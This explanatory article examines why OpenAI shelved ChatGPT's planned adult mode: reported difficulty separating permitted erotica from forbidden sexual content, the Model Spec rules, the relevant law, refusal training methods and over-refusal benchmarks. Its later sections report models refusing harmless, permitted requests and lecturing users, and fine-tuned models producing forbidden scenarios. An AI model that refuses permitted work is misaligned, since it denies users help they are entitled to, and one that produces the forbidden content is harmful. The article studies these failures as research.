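# Retraining ChatGPT models to write erotica while still refusing forbidden sexual content

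## What OpenAI planned and what was reported to go wrong

Adult mode was a planned ChatGPT setting that would have let adults who had verified their age generate erotic text. OpenAI shelved the project in March 2026. On 26 March the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that some of the obstacles were technical. According to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*, the company had difficulty both training models that had previously avoided erotic content and removing illegal behaviour such as bestiality and incest.

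OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to write sexual scenes between consenting fictional adults (permitted erotica) while still refusing certain other sexual content for every user, such as anything involving minors or non-consent (the forbidden categories). It is harder to build a model that distinguishes the two, however a user phrases the request, than one that refuses both or writes both.

### How a model learns to answer and to refuse

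A language model is a program that continues text by assigning a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers. Developers set the weights by running enormous quantities of text through the model while an algorithm adjusts them to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. Nobody writes rules into the weights by hand. If the text includes sexual fiction, the model learns to write it, and nothing in this first stage of training makes it stop at a forbidden scene.

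Post-training comes afterwards and shapes how the model answers. Developers typically start by training the model to imitate the answers in sample conversations. Then they have it produce several answers to the same request, have people or another model score them, and adjust the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Companies train the model to follow their content rules mainly at this stage. Most of what the model learned earlier stays in the weights, so a model that refuses to write something may still have the knowledge to write it.

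Refusal training, a part of post-training, teaches a model to decline certain requests. Developers collect requests that the rules forbid and reward the model for turning them down. No collection can include every possible wording, so the model has to generalise and decline similar requests too. This generalisation also causes over-refusal, where the model declines something the rules allow, such as a love scene in a novel. For the most serious category, child sexual abuse material, OpenAI describes two safeguards on its page about combating online child sexual exploitation. It trains models not to generate harmful output, and it removes abuse material from the training data so that a model does not develop the ability to produce it.

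The obvious way to build something like adult mode is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A developer would start with a model that declines sexual requests and train it on examples in which it fulfils the permitted ones. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it did exactly this. Fine-tuning changes the same weights the model uses for all its other answers, so training it to respond differently to one kind of request can also change how it responds to another.

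A classifier is a model that assigns a text or a user to a category, such as "forbidden" or "under 18". It usually returns a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the system acts. Lowering the threshold catches more forbidden text but also wrongly blocks more permitted text. Developers can use classifiers to sort data before training a model, or to check requests and answers while people are using the product. In an October 2025 document on user safety, OpenAI describes classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time. Such a classifier is separate from the chatbot's weights, so it can block an answer that the chatbot should have refused to write.

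### From announcement to shelving

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the plan in a post on X on 14 October 2025. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT 'Adult Mode' Yet Again*, he said OpenAI had restricted ChatGPT heavily to protect people with mental health problems, which made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without them. He said the company could now "safely relax the restrictions in most cases". Altman also promised "erotica for verified adults", as quoted in Tangermann's *Details Emerge About OpenAI's "Adult Mode"*, under a principle of treating adult users like adults. OpenAI aimed to allow this in December 2025, once age checks had rolled out more fully. Altman did not specify how far "erotica" would go, as heise's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* pointed out.

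The investor Mark Cuban, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and others immediately criticized the announcement. Cuban doubted that OpenAI could keep minors out. Altman answered that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the plan to the treatment of R-rated films, with protections for minors and leeway for adults. Content that harms others would stay off limits. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*, contrasted this with a podcast two months earlier, in which Altman expressed pride that OpenAI had resisted adding a "sex bot avatar" to ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, the Wall Street Journal (WSJ) later reported that staff had no advance notice of the announcement and that OpenAI had presented a new advisory council on wellbeing only hours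 before it.

OpenAI missed the December date. Fidji Simo, its head of applications, told The Verge that month that she expected adult mode in the first quarter of 2026 and that the company would first strengthen its age prediction, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI to launch ChatGPT 'adult mode' in early 2026* (2025). Age prediction uses account and usage signals to estimate whether a user is under 18. OpenAI began rolling it out worldwide in January 2026.

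OpenAI delayed the launch again in early March. Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'* credited Alex Heath of the publication Sources with the first report. A spokesperson said OpenAI wanted to prioritise intelligence, personality, personalisation and a more proactive ChatGPT because these mattered to more users. In a fuller statement, quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT*, the company said it still believed in the principle, "but getting the experience right will take more time". Android Authority took this to mean the launch was still some way off.

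The WSJ published its account of the project in mid-March; IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Advisers Alarmed as ChatGPT May Soon Let Users Have Erotic Conversations* reproduced the newspaper's post about the story, dated 16 March. Adult mode would be text only at launch, with no erotic images, voice or video. An OpenAI spokeswoman described the planned output as smut rather than pornography. Articles based on the WSJ's story disagree about how close the launch was. Tangermann took the WSJ to mean that OpenAI aimed to launch in about a month, whereas The Decoder said the launch was postponed indefinitely but that OpenAI still meant to release the feature.

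Ten days later the FT reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan. Akash Sriram of Reuters dated the FT report to Thursday 26 March, while The Next Web put it on Wednesday in *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). News outlets ran headlines saying OpenAI had dropped or buried the plan, but a spokesperson told the FT only that the erotic model was "on hold" with no clear timeline, according to Business Today, an Indian business magazine. When the news agency AFP asked for more, OpenAI said it had "nothing further to add" (*OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot*).

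Adult mode has stayed on hold. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT without romantic language or implied feelings for every user it can detect as under 18. On 6 September the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica described adult mode as postponed without a launch date but not cancelled (*ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos*, 2026). The existing restrictions still applied to users who asked for explicit material. News coverage since then has shown no sign of a revival.

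### Conflicting accounts of the technical problem

The first part of the technical claim is that OpenAI found it hard to get models to write erotica after training them to avoid it. Retellings of the FT report agree on this in substance. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026) mentioned the difficulty of retraining systems that OpenAI had long tuned to avoid explicit content. The Next Web reported that engineers found it harder than they expected to make such models produce explicit material reliably. Business Today described the goal as "nuanced adult conversations", which would make the problem partly one of quality and not only of refusals.

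The other part concerns the forbidden material, and reports differ on when the problem arose. Business Today reported that illegal or harmful material was hard to filter out of the datasets. Heise described similar trouble reliably removing illegal content from the training material, and Newser from sexual datasets. The Next Web described a later problem, in which models that OpenAI's engineers trained on datasets including sexual content also produced illegal scenarios, and those outputs were difficult to filter. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) also seems to describe a later problem, citing technical problems "in testing" that included trouble removing references to bestiality and incest. Engadget's wording, about removing illegal behaviour, fits either account.

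All of these accounts go back to one newspaper report, so the fact that three outlets give one version and two give the other doesn't show which is right. The outlets probably read the same few words differently. The Next Web gave the most detailed sequence of events, but it misdated the FT report and put the closure of Sora, OpenAI's video app, on the Monday of that week, while Engadget and Axios both put it on Tuesday, so its extra detail about the engineers deserves some caution.

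The difference matters because an engineer would address the two problems at different stages. Sorting a dataset happens before training. If a developer gathered 100,000 sexual stories, 3,000 of them in forbidden categories, and a classifier found 95% of those, 150 forbidden stories would remain as examples of what the model should write. But the developer would have time to get people to read the doubtful stories, or could discard them all and lose only some usable text.

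A filter has to check newly generated text while the user waits, and users can rephrase a request until something gets through. A filter that blocked everything doubtful would also block much of the permitted erotica the product was meant to provide. Even a small failure rate would produce many failures at ChatGPT's scale. It had 900 million weekly users in March 2026, according to Axios, so if 1% had turned on adult mode, nine million people would have been using it.

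A clean dataset would not necessarily prevent forbidden answers either. The model may have learned from such material in its first stage of training, or may combine ideas it learned separately, and fine-tuning on permitted erotica could weaken its refusals. A test would be to fine-tune two copies of the same model, one on the original dataset and one on a version checked by hand, and send both the same forbidden requests. If only the first complied, the cause would be the data, but if both did, better sorting would not be enough. OpenAI has not published such a comparison or any technical account of adult mode. Its models may have had both problems, with one contributing to the other, as The Next Web's version implies.

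An earlier WSJ report partly supports the FT's account. According to The Decoder's summary, the WSJ reported ten days before the FT that OpenAI was struggling to allow erotica while reliably blocking scenarios that involved non-consensual behaviour or child sexual abuse material. Retellings of the FT report mention bestiality and incest instead, but both reports describe difficulty allowing some sexual content while blocking the rest. The two newspapers may have spoken to some of the same people, so the WSJ report isn't independent confirmation, but it does make it unlikely that the FT's technical claim was a misunderstanding.

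OpenAI may have acknowledged that internal concerns and technical challenges contributed to the March delay, though the evidence is thin. The Decoder wrote that the company gave these reasons when explaining the delay, but the spokesperson's statement in Tom's Guide doesn't include them, only the remark about getting the experience right.

### The other reasons

OpenAI gave different reasons for shelving the feature. It told the FT that it wanted to do long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment to AI, because there was not yet enough "empirical evidence". It also said it wanted to concentrate on core products such as coding assistants.

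In January, OpenAI's council on wellbeing and AI, a group of eight researchers and experts, unanimously warned that AI erotica could make people unhealthily dependent on ChatGPT emotionally and that minors would find ways to access it, according to the WSJ as retold in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. One member, thinking of users who had taken their own lives after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, said that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI told the council that it would go ahead anyway. As a partial safeguard, ChatGPT would encourage users to seek relationships in the real world, a spokeswoman told the WSJ.

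Some employees shared these concerns, pointing to compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme content, and the crowding out of real relationships. Others asked how an erotic chatbot served the company's stated mission of benefiting humanity, and one senior employee told the FT that the issue was part of why they left.

Some investors wondered why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", according to an FT report quoted by The Next Web. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* listed a recent scandal among the things that had frightened investors: Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had produced sexual images of real people and of children. OpenAI was also facing at least eight lawsuits over deaths in which ChatGPT had allegedly played a part. Age checks were also unreliable, with a reported error rate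 above 10%.

The timing of the decision fits OpenAI's wider retreat from what executives called side quests. In the same week, the company closed Sora and scaled back shopping inside ChatGPT. It was also preparing for a possible stock market listing. Gus Hurwitz, a legal scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, told Axios that he would look at the decision first as "simply a pure business decision".

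No account establishes how much each reason mattered. Heise reported that criticism from investors and internal resistance had been decisive, and The Next Web wrote that the investors' objection may have been the deciding factor. The technical trouble probably strengthened their case, since every forbidden answer the models gave would have added legal and reputational risk to a product with little expected profit. But OpenAI might well have shelved adult mode in March 2026 even if its models had perfectly separated permitted erotica from forbidden content.

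## Which sexual content was to be allowed and which forbidden

OpenAI never published the content rules for adult mode. The nearest public guide is its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and has been revised repeatedly since the first draft in May 2024. OpenAI trains its models to follow the Spec. It says that they do not yet fully do so and that the public text may leave out some details, according to a copy of the December 2025 edition on the Chinese developer site CSDN.

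### The Model Spec on sexual content

Less than two weeks after Altman promised erotica for verified adults, OpenAI released an edition of the Spec dated 27 October 2025. The only content that OpenAI (2025) classes as prohibited is sexual content involving minors, which the model must never produce. Erotica, like gore, is classed as sensitive content, which the model may produce in certain contexts.

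The ban on sexual content involving minors applies "whether fictional or real". The model must not introduce such content, elaborate on it, justify it or suggest other ways to get it. The ban still applies if the content is put into a cipher or another language. The model may discuss the subject in sex education, or when someone recounts abuse, as long as it stays factual and avoids graphic detail. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a story about sex between a first-year high school pupil and a teacher. The model should refuse, and it can offer a story without sexual detail about the psychological, ethical and legal consequences.

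Under the erotica rule, the model should not write erotica or extreme gore, and it should not depict "illegal or non-consensual sexual activities". The rule has exceptions for settings that justify such content, for example an artistic work, a news report, or material about history or science. In OpenAI's example, a user requests a steamy story about two people on a train. The model should explain that it can't write explicit content, then write a steamy version that isn't explicit. Refusing to answer a plain question about the biology of intercourse would break the rules.

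The model has more freedom with text that a user supplies. In the April 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) let it translate, summarise or correct sensitive material as long as it added no new sensitive material, reasoning that the user already had the text. ChatGPT could therefore proofread an explicit chapter that it should have refused to write. The October edition forbids even this for sexual content involving minors.

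Each rule in the Spec has a level of authority, which determines who can override it. The ban on sexual content involving minors is at the highest level, "root", and no message in a conversation can override it. The erotica rule is one level lower, at "system". Developers and users can't override it, but OpenAI can with a system message, an instruction to the model that users generally don't see. In the copy on CSDN, OpenAI mentions a user's age as one reason to vary rules at this level.

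Adult mode would have fitted this structure quite well, because a system message could have relaxed the erotica rule for verified adults while the ban on content involving minors stayed in force. But the erotica rule also covers illegal and non-consensual sex, so OpenAI could not have switched it off entirely. It would have had to separate permitted erotica from the rest of the rule and train the model to recognise the difference.

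OpenAI had been considering a change for some time. Many users and developers wanted a "grown-up mode", according to a comment in both the April and October editions. OpenAI was exploring how to let them generate erotica and gore in age-appropriate contexts, with a "hard line" against uses such as sexual deepfakes and revenge porn. The comment doesn't mention incest or bestiality, the two categories that later appeared in press reports.

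### How the rules changed from 2024 to 2026

The first draft was stricter. Brown (2024) reported in the magazine *Reason* that in May 2024 OpenAI told its models not to serve any "Not Safe For Work" content, though it signalled that it was open to changing this. The February 2025 edition introduced the erotica rule with its list of exceptions, and the April edition kept the wording.

By October 2025 OpenAI had replaced the word "creative" in the April exceptions with "artistic". It gave no reason, but the old exception, read literally, could have cancelled the rule, because almost any erotic story is creative writing. OpenAI also moved the erotica rule down a level. In April the rule had the highest level of authority, then called "platform". In September, as OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* explain, the company separated the root level from the system level below it, and the erotica rule ended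 up at system level.

The third change was to the train example. In April OpenAI accepted either a bare refusal or a non-explicit story. The October edition lists only the story, with a short explanation of what the model won't write. This matches OpenAI's September change to the Spec's style of refusal, which moved towards safe completion, where the model gives as much help as the rules allow. A trainer who scored answers by the April edition would have fully rewarded a bare refusal, which the October edition no longer recommends.

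In December 2025 OpenAI added Under-18 Principles, which apply to users aged 13 to 17, whereas the root-level ban depends on the age of the characters. With a teenager, the model should refuse sexualised or violent immersive roleplay even if every character is an adult. In *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), OpenAI also promised to apply the under-18 experience when it was not confident of a user's age, and to let adults verify theirs. So the model might refuse an adult because of a wrong guess about their age rather than anything in the story.

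OpenAI clarified the principles on teenagers' relationships with the chatbot in August 2026. On 29 October it published a larger revision of the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes as a reorganisation around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the previous edition and found the red lines unchanged and the order of authority essentially the same. None of the comparison's sixteen headings concerns sexual content, which is only weak evidence that the erotica rule was unchanged, since Mowshowitz concentrated on what looked new and important.

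OpenAI's usage policies apply alongside the Spec, but they govern what customers do with its products. On its page about child sexual exploitation, OpenAI prohibits customers from sexualising anyone under 18, grooming minors or exposing them to sexual content. The ban on child sexual abuse material applies whether or not AI generated any part of it.

### What the law forbids

Press reports described the incest and bestiality scenarios as illegal. Most US states criminalise incest and nearly all criminalise bestiality, but writing a story about either act is not itself a crime. The Model Spec's phrase "illegal or non-consensual sexual activities" could cause the same confusion, because "illegal" there refers to what the characters do, not to the text.

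In the United States, sexual fiction is generally legal unless it is obscene. The Supreme Court set the test in *Miller v. California* (1973), and a work must meet all three conditions:

- The average person, applying community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest in sex.
- The work depicts or describes sexual conduct, as defined by state law, in a patently offensive way.
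- The work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

On the same day, in *Kaplan v. California*, the Court held that a book without pictures can be obscene.

US federal law defines child pornography as a visual depiction (18 U.S.C. § 2256). Section 1466A of the same title covers obscene visual depictions, including drawings and cartoons, even if the child doesn't exist. A written story about the sexual abuse of a child falls under neither section, though prosecutors can still use general obscenity law. In 2021 a federal jury in Texas convicted the operator of a website that published such stories along with some drawings, and an appeals court upheld most of the convictions in 2022. It is less clear how obscenity law would apply to a story that a chatbot writes for one person.

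Canadian and Australian laws against child sexual abuse material explicitly cover text. Section 163.1 of Canada's Criminal Code covers written material whose dominant characteristic is the description, for a sexual purpose, of sexual activity with someone under 18 that would be an offence under the Code. In *R. v. Sharpe* (2001), Canada's Supreme Court held that the section covers imaginary people as well as real ones, but made an exception for writing that a person creates alone and keeps strictly for private use. The Code also provides a defence for material that has a legitimate purpose, such as art, and poses no undue risk of harm to minors.

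Section 473.1 of Australia's federal Criminal Code covers material describing a person who is, or is implied to be, under 18 and engaged in sexual activity, but only if reasonable people would find the description offensive in all the circumstances. A court considers literary and artistic merit when deciding whether the description is offensive.

The ban on sexual content involving minors therefore has a direct legal basis in Canada and Australia and a partial one in the United States. OpenAI's rule goes further than these laws because it has no exception for literary merit and applies whether or not the activity would be a crime. For example, the general age of consent in Canada is 16, so section 163.1 might not cover a love scene between a 17-year-old and an adult, but ChatGPT should still refuse to write one under OpenAI's rule.

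The bans on incest, bestiality and non-consent involving fictional adults are mainly company policy. Obscenity law still applies, and in Canada it covers publications that unduly exploit sex together with violence or cruelty. But a typical novel with such a scene is legal in all three countries. Legislators have been stricter about images. In England and Wales, for example, section 63 of the Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008 makes it a crime to possess certain realistic pornographic images of sex with animals, but doesn't apply to text.

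The same is true of sexual content about real people. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. That law doesn't cover an explicit story about a named actor, although the actor might have grounds to sue.

OpenAI could therefore have chosen looser rules for some of the categories that its engineers reportedly struggled with. Allowing stories about incest between adults, for instance, would have given the model one less distinction to learn. The company had good reason not to, since investors were already worried about its reputation. It had much less choice about sexual content involving minors. The Spec also requires models to operate within applicable law, which can depend on where the user is, so OpenAI may need to block some text in one country that it could allow in another.

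### One story with different facts

Suppose a verified adult asks for an explicit love scene between two office colleagues. Both characters are invented, 30 years old, unrelated and willing. Under the October 2025 edition of the Spec, ChatGPT should write a non-explicit version, but adult mode was meant to allow the explicit one. The table changes one fact at a time and gives the likely verdict in adult mode. These verdicts are inferences from the Spec and press reports about the project, because OpenAI has not published its own.

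| What changes | Likely verdict in adult mode | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One colleague is 17 | Refuse | The root-level ban covers everyone under 18, whatever the local age of consent |
| The story gives no ages, but one character is in the first year of high school | Refuse | OpenAI treats such a character as a minor in its own example |
| The story gives no ages, and both characters have ordinary office careers | Write the scene | Nothing suggests that either is a minor |
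| One colleague does not consent | Refuse | The erotica rule separately names non-consensual activities |
| The colleagues are brother and sister | Refuse | Incest is a crime in most US states, and OpenAI reportedly tried to remove it |
| The colleagues are step-siblings who met as adults | Unclear | Their relationship would be legal in many places |
| One colleague is a real, named actor | Probably refuse | OpenAI promised a hard line on sexual deepfakes, though it may have meant only images |
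| The user is 16 | Refuse | The Under-18 Principles apply |
| The user pastes in the finished scene and asks for a summary | Summarise it, even without adult mode | The model may transform sensitive text that the user supplies |

Most of these requests share almost all their words with the original, so a model that classified them by general subject or explicitness would treat them alike. The retrained model has to identify the one fact that determines whether a request is allowed, and that fact may be less obvious in a real story than in the table.

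### Facts that a story leaves unclear

A character's age often has to be inferred, because few love scenes mention ages. A model that refused whenever it could not confirm that everyone was an adult would reject much of the permitted erotica, while one that assumed adulthood unless told otherwise would miss minors whose age was indicated only by a school year or a recent birthday. Details can also conflict, as when a narrator says a character is 19 but describes a child. Some fantasy characters are centuries old but look young. Under Australia's phrase "implied to be", a stated age does not settle the question, but someone still has to decide what the rest of the story implies.

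Consent is a matter of degree in much romantic fiction. A character may hesitate, agree under pressure, or sleep with an employer whom they can't easily refuse. Two characters may also agree beforehand that one will pretend to resist, which looks non-consensual to a reader who sees only the resulting scene. The October edition prohibits non-consensual activity without defining it, so labellers of training examples would need more detailed instructions. Otherwise two careful labellers could give the same passage opposite labels, and the model would learn from both.

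A story can reveal a fact that might make an earlier love scene forbidden. In Sophocles' *Oedipus Rex*, the hero discovers only after years of marriage that his wife is his mother. If a user revealed something similar in the fifth chapter of a story, the model could refuse to continue, but it would already have written the love scene in the third, which was acceptable at the time. Someone who read only the third chapter would label the scene permitted, while someone who read the whole conversation might label it forbidden.

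A model can also lose facts from earlier in a conversation. In the copy on CSDN, OpenAI tells the model to assume that earlier context still matters when it's unclear whether the user has changed the subject. A character introduced as 15 should therefore still be 15 many messages later, unless time has passed in the story. But when a conversation grows too long for the model to process, ChatGPT's software shortens it, giving priority to the newest and most relevant parts. If the software removed the message with the character's age, the model might continue the story without detecting that it involved a minor.

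The text may not show whether a character is a real person. A model can recognise a film star's name, but the name of a user's colleague or former partner looks like any other name. Better training would not solve this, because the model doesn't have the information.

OpenAI's published examples give little guidance on cases like these. The October edition illustrates its two rules on sexual content with the school story, the train story and the biology question, which are all fairly easy to judge. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the new examples in the October 2026 edition have answers too obvious to teach the model what to do in difficult cases. OpenAI may have more detailed guidance internally, and a model that reasons over a written policy before answering could use it. For adult mode, that guidance would have had to cover hesitant consent, missing ages and late revelations,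 since these are common in the fiction adults would have asked for.

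## How ChatGPT models were trained to refuse sexual requests

OpenAI has not published how it trained ChatGPT to refuse sexual requests specifically, but it has described its general methods. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), developers traditionally trained models like those behind ChatGPT to help as fully as possible if the rules allowed a request and to refuse outright if they didn't. OpenAI gives its earlier reasoning model o3 as an example. The company introduced safe-completion training with GPT-5 in August 2025.

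Adult mode would probably have started from GPT-5 or a later model. These models still learn what to refuse from example answers and rewards.

### From example answers to rewards

Developers first train the model to imitate example conversations in which forbidden requests get short refusals and permitted requests get helpful answers. If many of the sexual requests in these examples get the reply "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", the model becomes more likely to reply that way to similar requests.

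Raters then score the model's own answers. When a user requests a forbidden sexual scene, raters might score a brief refusal highest, a refusal that insults the user lower, and the scene itself lowest.

People can't rate every answer the model writes during training, so developers use the ratings they have to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how a person would rate an answer. In the usual design, the gap between two answers' scores determines the probability that a rater would prefer the higher-scoring one. A gap of 2 points means a probability of 88%.

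The last step is reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to earn higher scores from the reward model. The standard objective is to maximise the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

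- $x$ is a request from the training set $\mathcal{D}$, and $y$ is an answer to it.
- $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, which the algorithm adjusts.
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model with those weights gives answer $y$ to request $x$.
- $r(x,y)$ is the reward for that answer.
- $\mathbb{E}$ means the average, here over requests and over the answers the model gives.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, whose weights stay fixed.
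- $\mathrm{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. It is zero if they are identical.
- $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty matters because the reward model makes mistakes. Without it, the model could drift towards strange text that happens to score well.

In theory, the best solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the starting model writes a requested scene 90% of the time and refuses the other 10%, and a refusal earns 2 points more than the scene. With $\beta = 0.5$, the trained model would refuse 86% of the time. With a weaker penalty, $\beta = 0.25$, it would refuse 99.7% of the time. The scene can become very unlikely, but its probability never reaches zero.

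### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

Human ratings are expensive and go out of date when the rules change, and vague instructions leave raters to use their own judgement. In one OpenAI experiment, when rating answers to requests about self-harm, some raters preferred those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which wouldn't have helped users in other countries. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) proposed having a language model check answers against detailed rules. OpenAI has used this method since GPT-4, according to its event page *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule Based Rewards*.

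The method starts with a policy that assigns each kind of request to one of three response types:

- **Hard refusal:** a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help, with nothing added.
- **Soft refusal:** a more sympathetic reply that still declines, for example when a user asks about methods of self-harm.
- **Comply:** a helpful answer.

The researchers then broke good and bad behaviour down into propositions, which are simple true-or-false statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology", "contains judgmental language" and "contains disallowed content". A grader model reads the request and the answer and estimates the probability that each proposition is true. The researchers chose this approach because language models were more accurate at answering narrow questions than at applying a long policy all at once.

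A formula combines these probabilities with the score from an ordinary reward model, which the researchers had trained only on how helpful answers were:

$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c)=R_{\text{rm}}(p,c)+\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

Here $p$ is the request and $c$ is the answer. $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the ordinary reward. Each $\phi_i$ is a graded feature, such as the probability that the answer is judgmental, and $w_i$ is its weight. The total reward, $R_{\text{tot}}$, replaces $r$ in the reinforcement-learning objective.

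To set the weights, the researchers generated four answers to each of about 6,700 requests. For a request that called for a hard refusal, the four answers were a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer with the forbidden content. An algorithm then adjusted the weights until better answers tended to score at least one point higher than worse ones. People had to label only 518 answers, which the researchers used to improve the grader's instructions.

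Mu and colleagues compared the result with two other models. They had trained one only to be helpful, and the other also on safety ratings from people who had worked with similar rules for months. In a blind evaluation, members of the research team judged the answers as follows:

| Training | Answers without disallowed content | Safe requests answered | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
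| Human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean, a kind of average, of the other two columns. The rule-based model has the highest F1 score, but F1 weights unnecessary refusals and unsafe answers equally. By that measure, even the model without safety training scores higher than the one trained on human safety ratings.

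The models ranked differently on 790 unsafe requests from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The model trained on human ratings avoided disallowed content in 99.8% of its answers, the rule-based model in 96.0% and the helpful-only model in 69.3%. For sexual content involving minors, a developer would probably accept many more unnecessary refusals to reduce a 4% failure rate to 0.2%.

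These figures combine sexual content with hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, so they are weak evidence about erotica. In the researchers' example policy, the model should refuse illegal sexual content, such as rape or anything involving minors, but comply when asked to classify, translate or summarise sexual text, or to explain it for education. The policy has no category for erotica about consenting adults. The researchers stress that it is only an example and doesn't reflect any real policy.

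In principle, the method would suit a change like adult mode, because developers could add permitted erotica to the "comply" category and retrain the model without collecting thousands of new ratings. The grader would have to tell permitted scenes from forbidden ones. In the experiment, the largest grader was right 96.9% of the time about whether an answer contained disallowed content, but it would probably make more mistakes on stories with unclear ages or hesitant consent. Mu and colleagues also warn that the rules are harder to write for subjective tasks, such as writing a good essay. Writing good erotica is a similar task, so developers would still need human ratings for quality.

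Under the rules, judgmental language in a refusal also lowers the reward, but newer models have not consistently avoided it. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.3, and found that refusals were mostly explicit and strongly moralising. They warn that such replies can make users feel shamed. If ChatGPT refuses an adult's permitted request by mistake, the adult might find a lecture more annoying than the refusal itself.

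### Why blanket refusal is easy to learn

A model can get most of the reward for refusing sexual requests without learning exactly which ones the rules forbid. Suppose a training set has 1,000 sexual requests, and the model should refuse 950 and answer the other 50, such as questions about biology. A model that refused whenever it detected a sexual word would be right 95% of the time. Learning the real rule would improve only the remaining 5% of its responses.

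Developers can make this shortcut less rewarding by training on more permitted requests. Mu and colleagues used equal numbers of requests to refuse and to answer in their main experiments. When they varied the ratio, they found a clear trade-off between unsafe answers and over-refusal.

The mix of rated answers also matters. After its first training run on human ratings, their model scored perfectly on safety but refused every safe request in the test set. The raters had included too few bad refusals among the answers to safe requests, so the reward model scored refusals almost as high as helpful answers. This happened even though safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data. The researchers fixed the problem by adding a low-rated refusal for every safe request. The corrected model, whose results appear in the table, still refused about 15% of safe requests.

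Before adult mode, OpenAI's rules required the model to withhold explicit detail whether or not the characters consented. If a user asked for an explicit scene between two colleagues, the model was supposed to leave out the explicit detail whether both colleagues were willing or only one was. Training on such requests therefore gave the model little reward for basing its decision on consent, which is a further problem once erotica is permitted.

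OpenAI's models had to learn other distinctions about sexual content, such as how explicit a scene was, whether it involved minors and whether the user had supplied the text. But a model could have followed these rules fairly well without learning to tell whether characters in explicit fiction were willing, a distinction that adult mode required.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* explains that a model trained on large sets of labelled examples must infer the rules indirectly. If every example fits both "refuse non-consensual scenes" and "refuse explicit scenes", the labels don't show which rule the model should learn, and developers may not notice which one it has learned.

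### What over-refusal benchmarks measure

Researchers look for such shortcuts by testing models on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions of ten types, such as how to "kill" a computer process, and 200 unsafe questions for contrast. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system message, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% and partly refused another 2%.

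According to Röttger and colleagues, the likely cause is lexical overfitting, in which a model reacts too strongly to particular words. But models sometimes refused even when they had apparently recognized the context. Asked how to kill someone in the video game *Call of Duty*, Llama 2 answered that it couldn't give instructions for killing anyone "whether in a video game or in real life".

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, automated the process to build a much larger test. They had a language model write harmful requests in ten categories and turn each into several harmless ones, then kept those that a majority of three other models judged safe. The resulting test has 80,000 requests, including about 1,000 that several leading models refused. Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89,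 where 1 would mean identical rankings.

OR-Bench has a separate category for sexual content. On its hard subset, GPT-4o refused none of the harmless sexual requests, while Claude 2.1 refused all of them. Claude 3 Opus refused 39% in this category but 91% overall, so a model can be much more cautious about some subjects than others. An early version of GPT-3.5 refused 48% of the harmless sexual requests and a later one refused 2.5%, but the later version also answered more harmful requests across the benchmark.

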